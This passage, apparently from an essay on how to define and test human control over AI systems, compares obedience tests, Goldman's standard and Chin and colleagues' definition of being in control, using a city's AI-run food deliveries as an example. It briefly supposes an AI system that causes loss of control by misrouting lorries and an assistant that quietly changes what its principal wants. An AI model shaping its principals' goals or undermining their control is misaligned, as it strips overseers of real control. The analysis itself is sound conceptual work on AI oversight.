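Obedience is easier to test than Goldman's standard, because the tester does not need to find out what people know, what they would do or how much they would have to sacrifice. It also focuses on whether people can stop the system, which matters most if the system is dangerous. Someone who can stop a system but not restart it has limited power, but can still prevent further harm.

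When several people share control of a system, as on a committee, the tester has to choose which variable counts as the request. Setting the committee's decision to "stop" tests whether the system obeys the committee. Setting one member's vote to "stop" also tests the voting rule, so if the system keeps running, the reason may only be that the other members voted to continue.

### Control as setting and achieving goals

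All these accounts concern control *over* something, such as a system or an issue. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) instead define what it takes for people to be *in* control. People must be able to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. In their example, a farmer has a great harvest but goes hungry because he cannot cook. His influence over his land isn't enough to get him what he wants.

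The phrase "not a foregone conclusion" does some of the same work as Goldman's second condition. Someone who makes it their goal that the sun should rise tomorrow doesn't thereby control the sun. The rest of the definition covers more than responsiveness does. Chin and colleagues think that being in control requires four things:

- People can set goals, and reset them later.
- They have a working control loop: they can sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene.
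- They have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which the literature on control systems calls "requisite variety".
- The parts of the system they rely on have goals that fit sufficiently well with theirs and with one another's.

A city might use an AI system to run its food deliveries. The system carries out every order and stops whenever officials tell it to, so the officials control it by any test of responsiveness. But the lorries can carry only 60% of the food the city needs, and officials learn about shortages a week late. The officials therefore do not control the city's food supply by Chin and colleagues' definition, because they lack capacity and timely information. If they cannot agree on what they want delivered, like the three overseers with their three options, they also fail the definition's first requirement.

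People can also stay in control in Chin and colleagues' sense without controlling AI systems at all, as long as they can keep achieving what they care about. A city with good reserves and its own drivers could stay in control of its food supply even if it couldn't stop an AI system that sometimes disrupted deliveries. But an AI system can also make people lose control without gaining any itself. A scheduling system could do this by repeatedly sending lorries to the wrong places, even if it wasn't especially capable and didn't resist anyone.

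Chin and colleagues also treat control as relative to a person or group and to a level of goals. The officials might lose control of tomorrow's deliveries while keeping control of whether people have enough to eat this year. A measure of how one system responds to one instruction cannot capture this difference.

The definition is so broad that it is harder to identify what went wrong. The officials would lose control if a flood destroyed the roads, just as they would if the AI system disobeyed them. To find out how much the system contributed, an investigator would still have to ask what would have happened if the officials had given different orders or had never used the system. The definition also needs an account of when a goal is someone's own. If an assistant has changed what its principal wants, the principal can still set goals and reliably achieve them, even though the assistant chose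 those goals.
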